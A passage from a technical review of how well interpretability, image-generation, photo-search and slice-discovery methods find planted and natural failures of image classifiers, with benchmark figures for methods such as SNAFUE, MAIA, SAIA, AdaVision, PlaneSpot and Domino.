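None of these experiments tested whether a transparency method finds the errors of a classifier that nobody had tampered with. The audits of 2025 and 2026 come closest because many of their cues are natural, but the researchers still chose the attribute and exaggerated its link with the label. Other groups have planted triggers to test feature synthesis and mislabelled whole slices to test slice discovery, and it is also unclear whether their results carry over to naturally occurring errors.

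Planted defects are probably stronger than most natural ones, because researchers select them for strength. Adebayo and colleagues left out networks with a spurious score between 0.1 and 0.85. Cardozo and colleagues adjusted their cues to make the networks rely on them as much as possible. When Achara and colleagues included 500 birds of each kind on the unusual background, the network treated the groups almost equally, so they cut the number to 100. A network might well rely only moderately on a natural cue, and these procedures would exclude such a case. Success on planted defects is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on natural ones.

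Failure on planted defects is more informative, but it does not necessarily carry over to natural defects either. The CCM measure assumes that the auditor has no picture containing the cue, whereas a test set from the same source as the training data usually contains the same natural cues. An auditor checking a real network that relied on hospital tags would probably see many tagged X-rays, and the maps might well mark the tags. The auditor would then have to tell this network from one that ignores the tags, and the FAM-GT scores suggest that the maps are often bad at this.

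The ranking of methods is the result least likely to transfer to natural failures. Integrated gradients and caricatures swapped places when the planted defect changed from printed numbers to backdoors, although the same researchers planted both in the same type of network. Moving from planted to natural failures could easily have as large an effect. Xu and Gao (2026) found such a reversal in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, which tested programs that look for the faulty step in the logs of language-model agents. A simple word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on injected errors (66% against 48%) but lost to it on natural ones (20% against 55%), though the two kinds of error also came largely from different tasks.

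## Searches for failures outside the available test images

An attribution map of a test picture shows only how a classifier handles the features in that picture. If no test picture shows a cow on a beach, analysing the test set will not reveal what the classifier does with such a picture. Casper and colleagues therefore argue for methods that construct new pictures. They add that someone who already has pictures that expose a fault in a classifier may learn as much by checking its answers on them as by applying a transparency method.

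The argument for searching beyond the available test images is strongest for rare properties, which only an enormous test set would contain often enough, and for new combinations of properties, which a test set from the same source may not contain at any size. *Dataset Interfaces* (2023) gives the example of a developer who wants to test a classifier on plates with utensils beside them. The pictures should match ImageNet's other plates in background, camera angle and style, which makes them hard to collect. Generating the pictures avoids this difficulty, but somebody has to choose which of countless possible pictures to generate, and a failure on a generated picture may not occur on any photograph.

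### Twelve planted triggers

Casper and colleagues compared methods on a ResNet-50 in which they had planted 12 triggers, each of which pushes the network towards one wrong answer. A patch trigger is a small picture pasted into the image. A style trigger changes the texture of the whole image, for example to make it look as if it were made of jellybeans. A natural-feature trigger is an ordinary object that already appears in a photograph. To plant the patches and styles, the researchers altered about one training image in 3,000 and changed its label. For each natural feature, they relabelled about one image in 1,500 without altering the pixels. The success rate in the table is the share of validation images containing the trigger that the network gives the planted label.

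| Type | Trigger | Works on | Planted answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Patch | Clownfish | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Patch | Green star | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Patch | Strawberry | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Style | Jaguar | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Style | Elephant skin | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
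| Style | Jellybeans | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Style | Wood grain | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Natural feature | Fork | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Natural feature | Apple | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Natural feature | Sandwich | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Natural feature | Donut | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods under favorable conditions, using pictures that already contained a patch trigger. They measured how closely the map from each method, and from an edge detector, matched the area of the patch. Most methods did little or no better than the edge detector. On the benchmark's website, Casper and colleagues say that some did better, "but not by much", and single out occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the output changes.

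This comparison is somewhat unfair to the attribution methods. A smiley or a strawberry has strong outlines, so an edge detector highlights it without using the network at all, while a faithful attribution map scores lower if the network relies on only part of the patch. Still, a user who sees the patch highlighted cannot tell whether the network depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with hospital tags.

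The main experiment tested nine methods that need no picture of the trigger. Four were versions of activation maximisation, applied either to the logit of the planted answer or to internal units that feed into it. Another, TABOR, came from security research and is designed to reconstruct small triggers. The others were ordinary adversarial patches, two methods that use an image generator to make patches look more like real objects, and SNAFUE, which searches for natural patches. Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best on the method's objective.

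They then surveyed 1,000 people. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 participants, and a tenth group saw the pictures from all the methods together. For every trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, participants chose correctly 49% of the time on average. If they guessed at random whenever they failed to recognise a trigger, they recognised it about 42% of the time.

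No method was generally successful on style triggers. TABOR and two of the activation maximisation variants showed no convincing success on any type of trigger. Synthesising images for internal units worked less well than synthesising them for the logit, perhaps because the network spreads its response to a trigger over many units. The group shown the output of every method did best, though its lead over the best single method could be due to chance. Casper and colleagues also ran the test with CLIP in place of people, and CLIP did worse than they did.

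An audit would be harder than this test in at least two ways. The researchers supplied each method with the category that the planted trigger produces, whereas an auditor would have to produce and inspect pictures for all 1,000 categories, nearly all of them without a trigger. Participants also chose the trigger from a list of eight options, and someone who can pick out "fork" from such a list might not have named it unprompted.

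### Forks, cicadas and the ordinary test set

The natural-feature triggers look most like naturally occurring failures, because the network misclassifies unaltered photographs. But they are still planted defects, because they depend on relabelled training images.

This affects how easy the triggers are to spot. A fork stands out in a synthesised picture of a cicada because forks have nothing to do with cicadas. But forks naturally appear with food, so a fork in a synthesised picture of a meal looks normal. To recognise the fork as a trigger, a viewer would have to suspect that the network might classify any image containing a fork as food.

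The natural-feature triggers are also a poor example of a fault that a test set misses. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as in the training images, about 33 validation images contain a fork clear enough to act as a trigger. At a success rate of 31%, the network would label about ten of them "cicada". The set has only 50 images of real cicadas, so anyone who looked through the images labelled "cicada" would probably notice the forks. Synthesis is much easier to justify for patches and styles, which do not occur in the validation images, but the methods failed on styles.

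Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, describe a later public attempt to improve on these results. They report that one team set a new record on the benchmark, although style triggers remained hard to find. The same network contained four further natural-feature triggers that the organisers had kept secret, and five teams submitted guesses. All five found the spoon, four found the chair, three found the carrot, and three found the potted plant. Two teams found all four triggers. These were open-ended guesses by experts, so they are better evidence than multiple-choice answers.

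Both teams that found every secret trigger compared the damaged network with a normal one. One team used TextCAVs, a version of TCAV that takes a word instead of a set of concept pictures. It ranked thousands of words by how much more strongly the logit responded to them in the damaged network than in the normal one. The other team generated patches and checked them against the categories that only the damaged network confused with the planted answer.

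This approach is unlikely to work for natural failures. If a spurious cue is in ImageNet itself, the normal network has learned it too, so comparing the networks does not reveal it. The organisers call their benchmark a basic sanity check.

### Pasting natural patches

Synthesised pictures are often hard to describe, and even a recognisable one may fool a network through a hidden pattern rather than the object people see in it. SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings) avoids both problems by using pieces of real images. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) applied it to a normal ImageNet classifier.

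The method starts with artificial patches that push the network's classification of pictures from one category towards another. It then searches about 265,000 natural images for those that produce activity inside the network most similar to that of the patches, and tests the best candidates by pasting them into pictures. The network classified envelopes as cartons when a cat was pasted onto them, and tandem bicycles as tricycles when the pasted image showed a young child. Both examples suggest a spurious cue that a person can describe, and nobody had to suspect either cue beforehand.

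For pairs of similar categories, 6.9% of the 50,000 selected patches worked at least half the time. For comparison, the researchers pasted in pieces cut from the middle of pictures of the target category, and 10.4% of those worked. SNAFUE's patches were therefore about two thirds as likely to succeed as pieces of the target object, although the method excludes patches that the network already associates with the target. For dissimilar pairs, such as clothing and traffic objects, 0.1% of patches worked at least half the time.

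None of these errors is a naturally occurring failure, because every test picture is a composite. A pasted rectangle can hide part of the envelope, and it puts the cat at a size and position that no photographer would choose. The result does suggest looking for photographs of cats with envelopes. Counting the classifier's errors on those would show whether the weakness matters outside the experiment, but the study did not include this step.

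### Generating, captioning and generating again

Image generators that work from a written description can produce a whole scene instead of a composite. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, used one to search for failures of an undamaged ResNet-50. Their program works in a loop:

1. It generates many pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measures how often the classifier gets them wrong.
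2. It groups the misclassified pictures, and a captioning model describes each group.
3. It generates new pictures from each caption and measures the error rate again.
4. It shortens the captions that raise the error rate, to find the words responsible.

A caption z describes a failure for the label y if

P(wrong | y, z) > P(wrong | y)

where both probabilities refer to generated pictures. The third step is a real strength, because new pictures made from the description guard against false patterns like the one in the example of zebras with people.

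Wiles and colleagues chose three categories at random and, for each, selected one wrong answer to investigate. They counted only serious errors, in which the classifier's top three answers included neither the correct category nor a closely related one.

| Category and wrong answer | Words added to the prompt | Any serious error | The chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, called a snow leopard | "the background is green" | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
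| Fly, called a bee | "it is on a flower" | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish, called a chainlink fence | "it is in a net" | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% |

The last row corresponds to a 3,721-fold increase, but the classifier still makes this mistake on less than 2% of crayfish in nets. The largest rise in serious errors overall is about 5 percentage points, far below the 20 points that Johnson and colleagues required for a blind spot. The search also needs many pictures when an error is rare. Measuring the first figure for snow leopards took more than nine million.

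The loop can miss worse failures that are easy to think of. When the researchers tried Persian cats walking in snow, the classifier made serious errors 8.15% of the time, compared with 0.64% for the green background that the program had found. The generator rarely puts a cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it, so the program had few such errors to describe.

### How many failures carried over to photographs

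Wiles and colleagues also searched for matching photographs on Google. In a first check, with 30 photographs per query, the classifier mislabeled two of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the ordinary flies. It mislabeled four of the crayfish in nets as fences, but none of the ordinary crayfish. These are real errors in the predicted direction, though there are few of them. If the setting made no difference, both fly errors would fall among the flower pictures by chance about one time in four, and all four crayfish errors would fall among the net pictures about one time in 18.

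A larger check used 36 other pairs of categories, the first 100 photographs for each query, and five ResNet-50 networks. The predicted error occurred for only six pairs. Wiles and colleagues report that it became more common in all six when the query included the description. The table lists four of these pairs.

| Category and wrong answer | Description | Generated pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
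| Robin, called a hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032% → 7.35% | 1.10% → 10.31% |
| African chameleon, called an agama | Orange and white, holding a stick | 0.15% → 1.01% | 1.70% → 4.35% |
| Lighthouse, called a submarine | On a small island at the horizon | 0.041% → 12.5% | 0.38% → 2.68% |
| Lighter, called a candle | With a flame | 5.37% → 41.67% | 0.65% → 2.63% |

The flying robins are the best result. The program found a weakness of an ordinary classifier that can be described in words, without using a labelled photograph of it. The classifier then made the error on about one in ten photographs of flying robins.

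For the other 30 pairs, the error rate on photographs was zero both with and without the description. Wiles and colleagues suggest that there were too few photographs to reveal the errors. This is plausible for most of the pairs, but eight had error rates above 5% on generated pictures, so 100 photographs should have contained several errors. For white envelopes with a red dot, which the classifier called ping-pong balls, the rate on generated pictures was 75%. Either the search engine returned photographs that did not fit the description, or the classifier makes these errors only on generated pictures. Both explanations are possible because the program downloaded the photographs automatically.

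*DiG-IN* (2023) had similarly mixed results when it searched for real photographs that reproduced CLIP errors found with generated images. It searched LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images. The search found many arch bridges that CLIP classified as steel arch bridges, and many spoons on wooden tables that it classified as wooden spoons. The result for waffles classified as waffle irons was less clear, because a second classifier, expected to handle them better, was also confident in that label for some of them. A search for a bar in outer space, which CLIP had confused with the space bar on a keyboard, returned only a few suitable images.

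### When the generator is at fault

A classifier can fail on a generated picture for reasons that don't apply to photographs. The picture may not show the intended object. Wiles and colleagues found that their generator drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time even for unambiguous prompts, a rate similar to some of the error rates they were measuring. One picture meant to show a saltshaker with a slice of lemon contained a lemon but no saltshaker. The object may also look unusual. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature.

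The comparison with a plain prompt removes part of this problem. If the generator's pictures have an odd texture that confuses the classifier, the texture affects both error rates and does not explain the difference between them. But the comparison does not help when the added words lead to faulty pictures. For example, a generator prompted for a crayfish in a net might draw a large net and hardly any crayfish, and "chainlink fence" would then be a reasonable answer.

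When a second generator, DALL·E 2, produced the images, the classifier labelled none of 30 plain flies as bees, but it mislabelled nine of 30 flies on flowers that way. The error is therefore not due to a quirk of the first generator, though it could still come from quirks that generators share because they all learned from images on the web. In another test, a second ResNet-50, trained from a different initialization, misclassified 78% of the 12,332 generated images that had fooled the first. Most of these errors are therefore not peculiar to one classifier, but the test used only generated images, so it does not show whether photographs would fool either classifier.

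Generated pictures can also understate how often a classifier fails. On ImageNet's test photographs, the ResNet-50 failed on 16% of Persian cats, 8% of flies and 18% of crayfish. On pictures generated from the plain prompts, all three rates were below 1%, apparently because the generator draws typical, clearly visible animals. A search that starts from such pictures can overlook many failures that are already in the test set.

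Editing a real picture keeps more of its natural detail. *LANCE* (2023) captions a test image, has a language model change one aspect of the caption, and generates a new version of the image that should otherwise match the original. A change in accuracy then suggests that the edited aspect is responsible, provided the generator changed nothing else.

Generators have improved since 2023, but they still have trouble with unusual scenes, which a search for failures needs most. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers checked pictures generated to contradict common expectations. They accepted 89% of those meant to show an unexpected colour, but only 36% of those meant to show an unexpected number of objects and 39% of those meant to show an unexpected spatial arrangement. Some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or of poor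 quality. Without this check, a search would count many of the generator's mistakes as classifier failures.

### Agents that propose and test hypotheses

The loop of Wiles and colleagues follows a fixed procedure, but since 2024 researchers have given language models the tools to design their own experiments. The first such system for vision models was MAIA, which Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) present in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. It uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images. The agent writes short programs that find the real images that produce the strongest response in a unit or category, generate or edit images, and record the network's response. It revises its hypothesis after each experiment and finally reports a description in words.

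MAIA described artificial units about as well as human experts did. The test used 85 units with known behavior, such as responding to dogs only if there is a leash. Judges who knew the right answer preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time. In another test, MAIA studied a network trained on artificial pictures of dogs, in which each breed usually appeared on one kind of background. From 50 internal units, it picked 22 that seemed to respond to the breed and not the background. A new classifier that used only those units reached 84% accuracy when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73% for the original network.

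There is much less evidence on natural targets. The researchers asked MAIA to find settings in which an ordinary ResNet-152 gives an ImageNet category a low probability. They describe this as exploratory and say it revealed only broad kinds of failure. They did not measure how often the network misclassified photographs matching those settings. They also warn that the agent needs human supervision because it tends to confirm its own hypotheses and draw conclusions from a few pictures.

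*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this tendency with SAIA, an agent that has to test each conclusion before reporting it. A separate language model writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten for pictures that should score low. If the two sets of scores are too close, the agent gets the results back and starts another round. In one run, the agent first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational setting. The test pictures showed that the scores depended on a child playing with the bear, so the agent changed its hypothesis. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and ten rounds cost about $3.

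The planted targets were 130 models with 18 types of dependence. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for an attribute. For example, the score for a bird falls if there is no beach in the background. A language model compared SAIA's descriptions with those of three simpler methods, including an agent like MAIA. When the dependence was strong, it judged SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth 59% to 62% of the time, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no difference. When a model required two attributes at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four of five models, and the agent without self-testing found both in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five.

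These targets are simpler than a trained network with a natural fault. The researchers planted only one or two attributes in each, and a person can name them. The artificial models also fit the assumption built into the agent, that a short sentence can describe the fault.

Li and colleagues used CLIP and YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in street scenes, as natural targets. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The researchers then collected real images with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores, which are on different scales for the two models.

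| Model and object | Attribute | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | Seen from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The scores differed in the predicted direction in every case. This includes a fifth case, CLIP's recognition of wine glasses, although the gap there was only 0.01 on real images. CLIP's gaps were smaller on real images than on generated ones, while YOLOv8's were much larger. Generated images were therefore a fair guide to the direction of an effect but not to its size.

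These figures are scores, not error rates. A score of 0.07 probably means that YOLOv8 misses most of these pedestrians, but a fall from 0.25 to 0.23 might not change any of CLIP's answers. The real images also don't show that the crosswalk itself matters, because people on crosswalks tend to be close to the camera and in full view, which makes them easier to detect. The generated pictures control such differences better, so the two kinds of evidence are more convincing together than either is alone.

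Li and colleagues also tested the effect of generator failures by replacing half of the agent's prompts with blanks, which produced pictures unrelated to the experiment. The agent detected the problem in 80% of the trials and ignored the pictures or changed its approach. Subtler faults are harder to handle. The generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie", which hides any dependence on gender. The agent still detected a planted preference for men, but needed more rounds when the generator had the same bias.

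### Searching billions of photographs

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, which retrieves real photographs from LAION-5B instead of generating images. The user types a description, such as "banana", and CLIP finds matching photographs. The user then marks some of the classifier's answers as right or wrong, and the next search favours photographs that resemble the errors. A language model suggests further descriptions.

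Forty people with graduate-level training tested undamaged models using AdaVision and a plain search that did not learn from earlier errors. Sixteen of them tested ViT-H/14, a large classifier, on bananas and brooms, for which it was about 90% accurate. They were told to accept any answer that named an object in the picture. They found that the model tends to label images with kitchen countertops as microwaves and images with witch's hats as cauldrons. Across all the tasks, people found almost twice as many errors with AdaVision as with the plain search. In sessions of 15 to 20 minutes, 12 of the 40 found at least two distinct weaknesses with AdaVision, compared with one using the plain search.

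These failures occurred naturally and people found them outside the test set, so they are more relevant than anything in the trigger benchmarks. But AdaVision shows its users only the classifier's answers. Neither it nor the loop of Wiles and colleagues uses attribution maps, concept scores or internal units of the network under test, and SAIA needs only a score for each picture. The most direct evidence of natural failures therefore supports testing on more varied pictures, but provides little information about the value of looking inside the network.

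Gao and colleagues say that the failures they found have error rates orders of magnitude higher than those found by Wiles and colleagues. Much of this gap may come from differences in method. Wiles and colleagues sampled pictures at random for each caption and ignored mild errors, and their generator produced easy pictures. AdaVision searches for photographs like those the classifier has already got wrong. It is therefore good for collecting errors but, like ImageNet-A, not for estimating how often the classifier would fail in use.

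## Automatic grouping of test errors into failure types

Slice discovery sorts the errors a classifier makes on the test set, whereas methods that use image generators or photo searches look for failures outside it. A slice discovery program takes the classifier, a set of labelled images and the classifier's answers, and searches for groups of similar images on which the classifier does badly.

Automatic grouping extends held-out testing, because the program needs class labels to identify which answers are wrong. It cannot find a slice that is missing from the test set, and a slice with only a few test images is as hard to confirm as it is in any other test. But it does not require labels for factors such as pose and background, and it might find groups that a fixed list of factors, like that of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, leaves out.

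### PlaneSpot step by step

Most methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers for each image that should be similar for similar images. They may shorten this list, then group the images and rank the groups. Plumb and colleagues designed a simple method of this kind, PlaneSpot, which handles one category at a time. For cows, it works as follows:

1. It runs the cow photographs through the classifier and records the activations of the last feature layer (512 numbers in a ResNet-18, a small standard network) and the confidence for "cow".
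2. A program called scvis, originally used to identify types of biological cell, compresses the activations to two numbers, so that each photograph becomes a point on a plane.
3. PlaneSpot adds the confidence as a third coordinate, multiplied by a weight w.
4. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the points as samples from several overlapping clouds and estimates the centre and shape of each. It chooses the number of clouds that best balances a close fit against simplicity.
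5. It ranks the resulting groups by their error rate times their number of errors.

Each group's score is its error rate multiplied by its number of errors, so the ranking favours groups that are high in both. A group of 40 photographs with 20 errors scores 0.5 × 20 = 10. A group of five photographs that are all misclassified scores 5, and a group of 200 with 20 errors scores 2.

The weight w balances how the classifier represents the photographs against how confident it is. If w is zero, the groups depend only on the representation, and errors may end up mixed with many correct answers. If w is very large, a group may have nothing in common except low confidence. PlaneSpot returns sets of images, and a person still has to work out what each set shows.

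### Domino and Spotlight

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, use CLIP's embedding instead of the classifier's own. Their mixture model also takes the correct label y and the predicted label ŷ into account. It chooses its slices to make the following quantity large, multiplied over all images:

Σ P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

The sum runs over the slices j, z is the image's embedding, and γ sets the weight of the labels relative to the embedding. With a high γ, slices tend to contain one type of error, such as cows classified as boats, even if the images look less alike.

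Domino also uses CLIP to describe its slices in words. It subtracts the category's average embedding from the slice's and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. In tests on natural images, its first choice among thousands of phrases was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Methods like this can also produce nonsense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", which *HiBug2* quotes from the study that introduced AdaVision.

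d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, do not divide up the whole test set. They search the classifier's last feature layer for one region with a high average loss. An image with activations x gets the weight

k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0)

where μ is the centre of the region and a larger τ makes the region smaller. The program adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, but the weights must add up to at least a chosen minimum, 2% of the images in the vision experiments. Without that minimum, the region would shrink to the single worst image. To find another region, the program reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

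d'Eon and colleagues ran Spotlight on ordinary classifiers and compared the results with a plain list of the images with the highest loss. For a classifier that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, the list was a jumble of hidden faces, poor lighting and blur. Each of Spotlight's regions had a theme, including faces in profile, young children, and Black faces in poor lighting. On chest X-rays, two regions contained images with very high contrast and images with the letter "R" at the side, but both patterns were also easy to see in the plain list. The researchers named the themes themselves and did not test them on new photographs. The results suggest that grouping can make natural failures easier to notice, though its advantage over looking through the errors varies.

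### Barlow and its evaluation with engineers

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) relies more on transparency methods. Its program, Barlow, takes features from an adversarially trained network because such features are easier to visualise. It selects the 20 features most informative about whether the classifier is right, and trains a small decision tree to predict errors from them. For each feature, the user sees the six images that activate it most, maps of where it is active, and versions of the images altered to strengthen it.

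In one example, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of ImageNet's purses. Barlow split the purses by a feature that seemed to respond to buckles. Images where the feature was weak had an error rate of 41.8% and contained 64% of the errors. These figures imply that such images made up about 47% of the purses and that the error rate on the rest was about 21%. The split is informative, but the classifier still recognised most purses without a visible buckle. The error rate for the weak-feature group was also only 11 points above the overall rate, which would fail the 20-point test that Johnson and colleagues used for descriptions of blind spots.

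Singla and colleagues computed these figures on ImageNet's training images because there are about 1,300 per category, compared with 50 in the validation set. This makes the groups larger, but the errors may differ from those on images the classifier was not trained on.

The researchers also asked 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft to use Barlow. In one-hour sessions, each examined two decision trees and proposed ways to reduce the errors. All 14 could describe the features in at least one tree, and ten could do so in both. One participant thought that a feature used for seat belts actually detected hair. Another suspected that the classifier recognised water jugs only in professional photographs or against a clean background. The most common suggestion was to collect more data.

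The participants were enthusiastic, but the study had no comparison group that looked through the same errors without Barlow, and nobody checked the suspected cues on other photographs. The first tree also came from a set whose features crowd workers had rated easy to describe. The study is therefore evidence that engineers can interpret Barlow's output and get ideas from it, but it does not establish that those ideas were correct.

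### Starting from tags instead of clusters

*HiBug2* calls methods such as Domino "slice-then-tag", because they form groups first and describe them afterwards. A group formed this way may have no good description. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) measured how well distance in CLIP's embedding reflects properties that people can name, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes. Pairs of photographs with at least five attributes in common were farther apart than random pairs 34% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if distance were unrelated to the attributes. Nearby photographs therefore tend to share properties, but a cluster will often include images that don't fit its description.

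PRIME describes the images before grouping them, rather than after. A tagging model lists what it recognises in each photograph, such as "snow" or "branch". PRIME then calculates the classifier's accuracy for every combination of up to four common tags within a category. It reports a combination if enough images have those tags, accuracy on them is well below accuracy for the whole category, and no tag is redundant. For a combination of three tags, removing any one of them must usually raise accuracy by at least five points.

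An ordinary classifier recognised 86% of apes but only 42% of those in photographs tagged as black, hanging and branch. On photographs that PRIME had not used in its search, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two, and 69% to 73% with one. This is good evidence of a natural failure because the classifier did about as badly on new photographs that matched a description chosen beforehand. The tags can still be ambiguous. "White" may refer to the animal or to something beside it, so a developer would have to look at the photographs before collecting more.

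HiBug2 also starts from tags, but a language model chooses the attributes and assigns their values. The model looks for features of the main object, the background and the whole image, including ones that might blur the boundary between two categories. Adding a condition can never make a group larger, so the program speeds up its search of the combinations by skipping all subgroups of any group with fewer than ten images. For three classifiers tested on five types of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086, 499 and 384 error slices.

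These numbers are hard to interpret, because the slices overlap and some of them may be due to chance. A group of at least ten images counts as an error slice if its accuracy is more than 20 points below the overall figure. With an overall accuracy of 78%, a group of ten images that is no harder than average has about a one in 20 chance of qualifying. A program that checks thousands of small groups will therefore report some that are not real weaknesses, so the slices need to be tested on new images.

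A repair experiment gives indirect evidence that many of the slices are useful. When the researchers retrained a ResNet-18 with 500 additional images chosen to match its worst slices, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%, so choosing images by slice added about two points.

To predict slices missing from the test images, the program either changed one tag in a known error slice or used a language model to suggest which combinations of tags should be difficult. The classifier's performance was 7.6% lower than overall on slices found by the first method and 18.4% lower on those found by the second, although the language model had no information about the classifier. For this task, general knowledge of what makes bears hard to tell apart predicted difficult slices better than the classifier's known errors did.

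### Discovery rate and false discovery rate

The examples so far show what slice discovery can find, but not how much it misses. To measure this, Plumb and colleagues compare the groups a method returns with a complete list of the classifier's blind spots. A group belongs to a blind spot if at least a chosen share of its images come from that blind spot. A blind spot counts as found if the groups belonging to it together contain at least a chosen share of its images. Then

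discovery rate = blind spots found / all blind spots

false discovery rate = groups that belong to no blind spot / all groups returned

Suppose a classifier has exactly two blind spots, cows on beaches (50 test images) and cows at night (20 test images), and a method returns four groups with no images in common.

| Group | Images | Cows on beaches | Cows at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 27 | 0 |
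| B | 18 | 16 | 0 |
| C | 18 | 0 | 11 |
| D | 15 | 1 | 2 |

With both thresholds at 80%, groups A and B belong to the beach blind spot, because 90% and 89% of their images show cows on beaches. Together they contain 43 of the 50 beach images (86%), so the method has found that blind spot. Only 61% of group C shows cows at night, so C belongs to neither blind spot. The discovery rate is 1/2, and the false discovery rate is 2/4.

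If both thresholds drop to 50%, C belongs to the night blind spot and contains 11 of the blind spot's 20 images, which is enough for the blind spot to count as discovered. The discovery rate rises to 2/2 and the false discovery rate falls to 1/4, although the groups have not changed. Discovery rates are therefore comparable only if the thresholds are the same.

### SpotCheck and photographs of zebras

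Plumb and colleagues planted blind spots in image classifiers so that they would have a complete list of them. In the SpotCheck benchmark, a ResNet-18 classifies computer-drawn pictures by whether they contain a square. For each network, they mislabelled the training pictures in one to three chosen groups, such as large blue squares with an orange circle on a grey background. The 100 resulting networks were about 99% accurate outside these groups and almost always wrong inside them.

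They then repeated the experiment on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. One network, built to detect animals, had two planted blind spots. The first was zebras, and the second was elephants with people. The COCO networks may also have had natural blind spots, which made it impossible to calculate a false discovery rate.

| Method | SpotCheck: discovery rate | SpotCheck: false discovery rate | COCO: discovery rate |
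|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

The methods did much worse on photographs, even though the COCO test was easier, with a threshold of 50% rather than SpotCheck's 80%. Even the best method missed about half of the planted blind spots. Domino probably overtook Spotlight partly because CLIP was trained on photographs and represents them better than drawings. But PlaneSpot, like Spotlight, uses the classifier's own features, so Spotlight's fall from 79% to 14% must have other causes too.

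One likely cause is tuning. The researchers chose each method's settings using 20 additional SpotCheck networks with known blind spots, and they consider the settings for COCO probably less than ideal. A developer with a new classifier has no list of blind spots to tune on. There may also be no single setting that works for everything. Two minimum sizes for Spotlight's region did about equally well on average but differed in whether they found broad or narrow blind spots.

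All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a network had several. Much of this drop came from groups that merged images from different blind spots. If half of a group shows cows on beaches and half shows cows at night, the group matches neither blind spot when 80% of its images must come from one, and a person who looks through it may see no pattern. Results from networks with a single planted fault therefore look too optimistic, since a real classifier probably has many.

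Rare blind spots were also harder to find. A blind spot defined by more conditions contains fewer test images, and in SpotCheck the methods other than Spotlight found fewer of these narrow blind spots. On COCO, all four methods did worse on combinations such as elephants with people than on a single kind of animal. Slice discovery therefore works worst on the patterns that a person would also have the most trouble finding by looking through the errors.

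### Why misclassified zebras can be misleading

Real errors can also suggest a false conclusion. If a model correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a method that returns only the misclassified 10% makes it look as if the model generally fails on such photographs.

The program's selection of images can mislead the reader, who describes the group in words that also fit the images the program left out. Judging a method by the error rate of its groups adds to the problem, because a random set of misclassified images also has an error rate of 100%.

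Some methods are more prone to this problem than others. PlaneSpot uses the classifier's confidence as a coordinate, which can separate the misclassified zebras from similar ones that the classifier recognised. Spotlight's weights depend only on an image's position in the embedding, so correctly classified images in the region count too, though the region may still be narrower than the phrase a person uses to describe it. PRIME largely avoids the problem because it calculates accuracy over every image with the tags and then repeats the calculation on other photographs.

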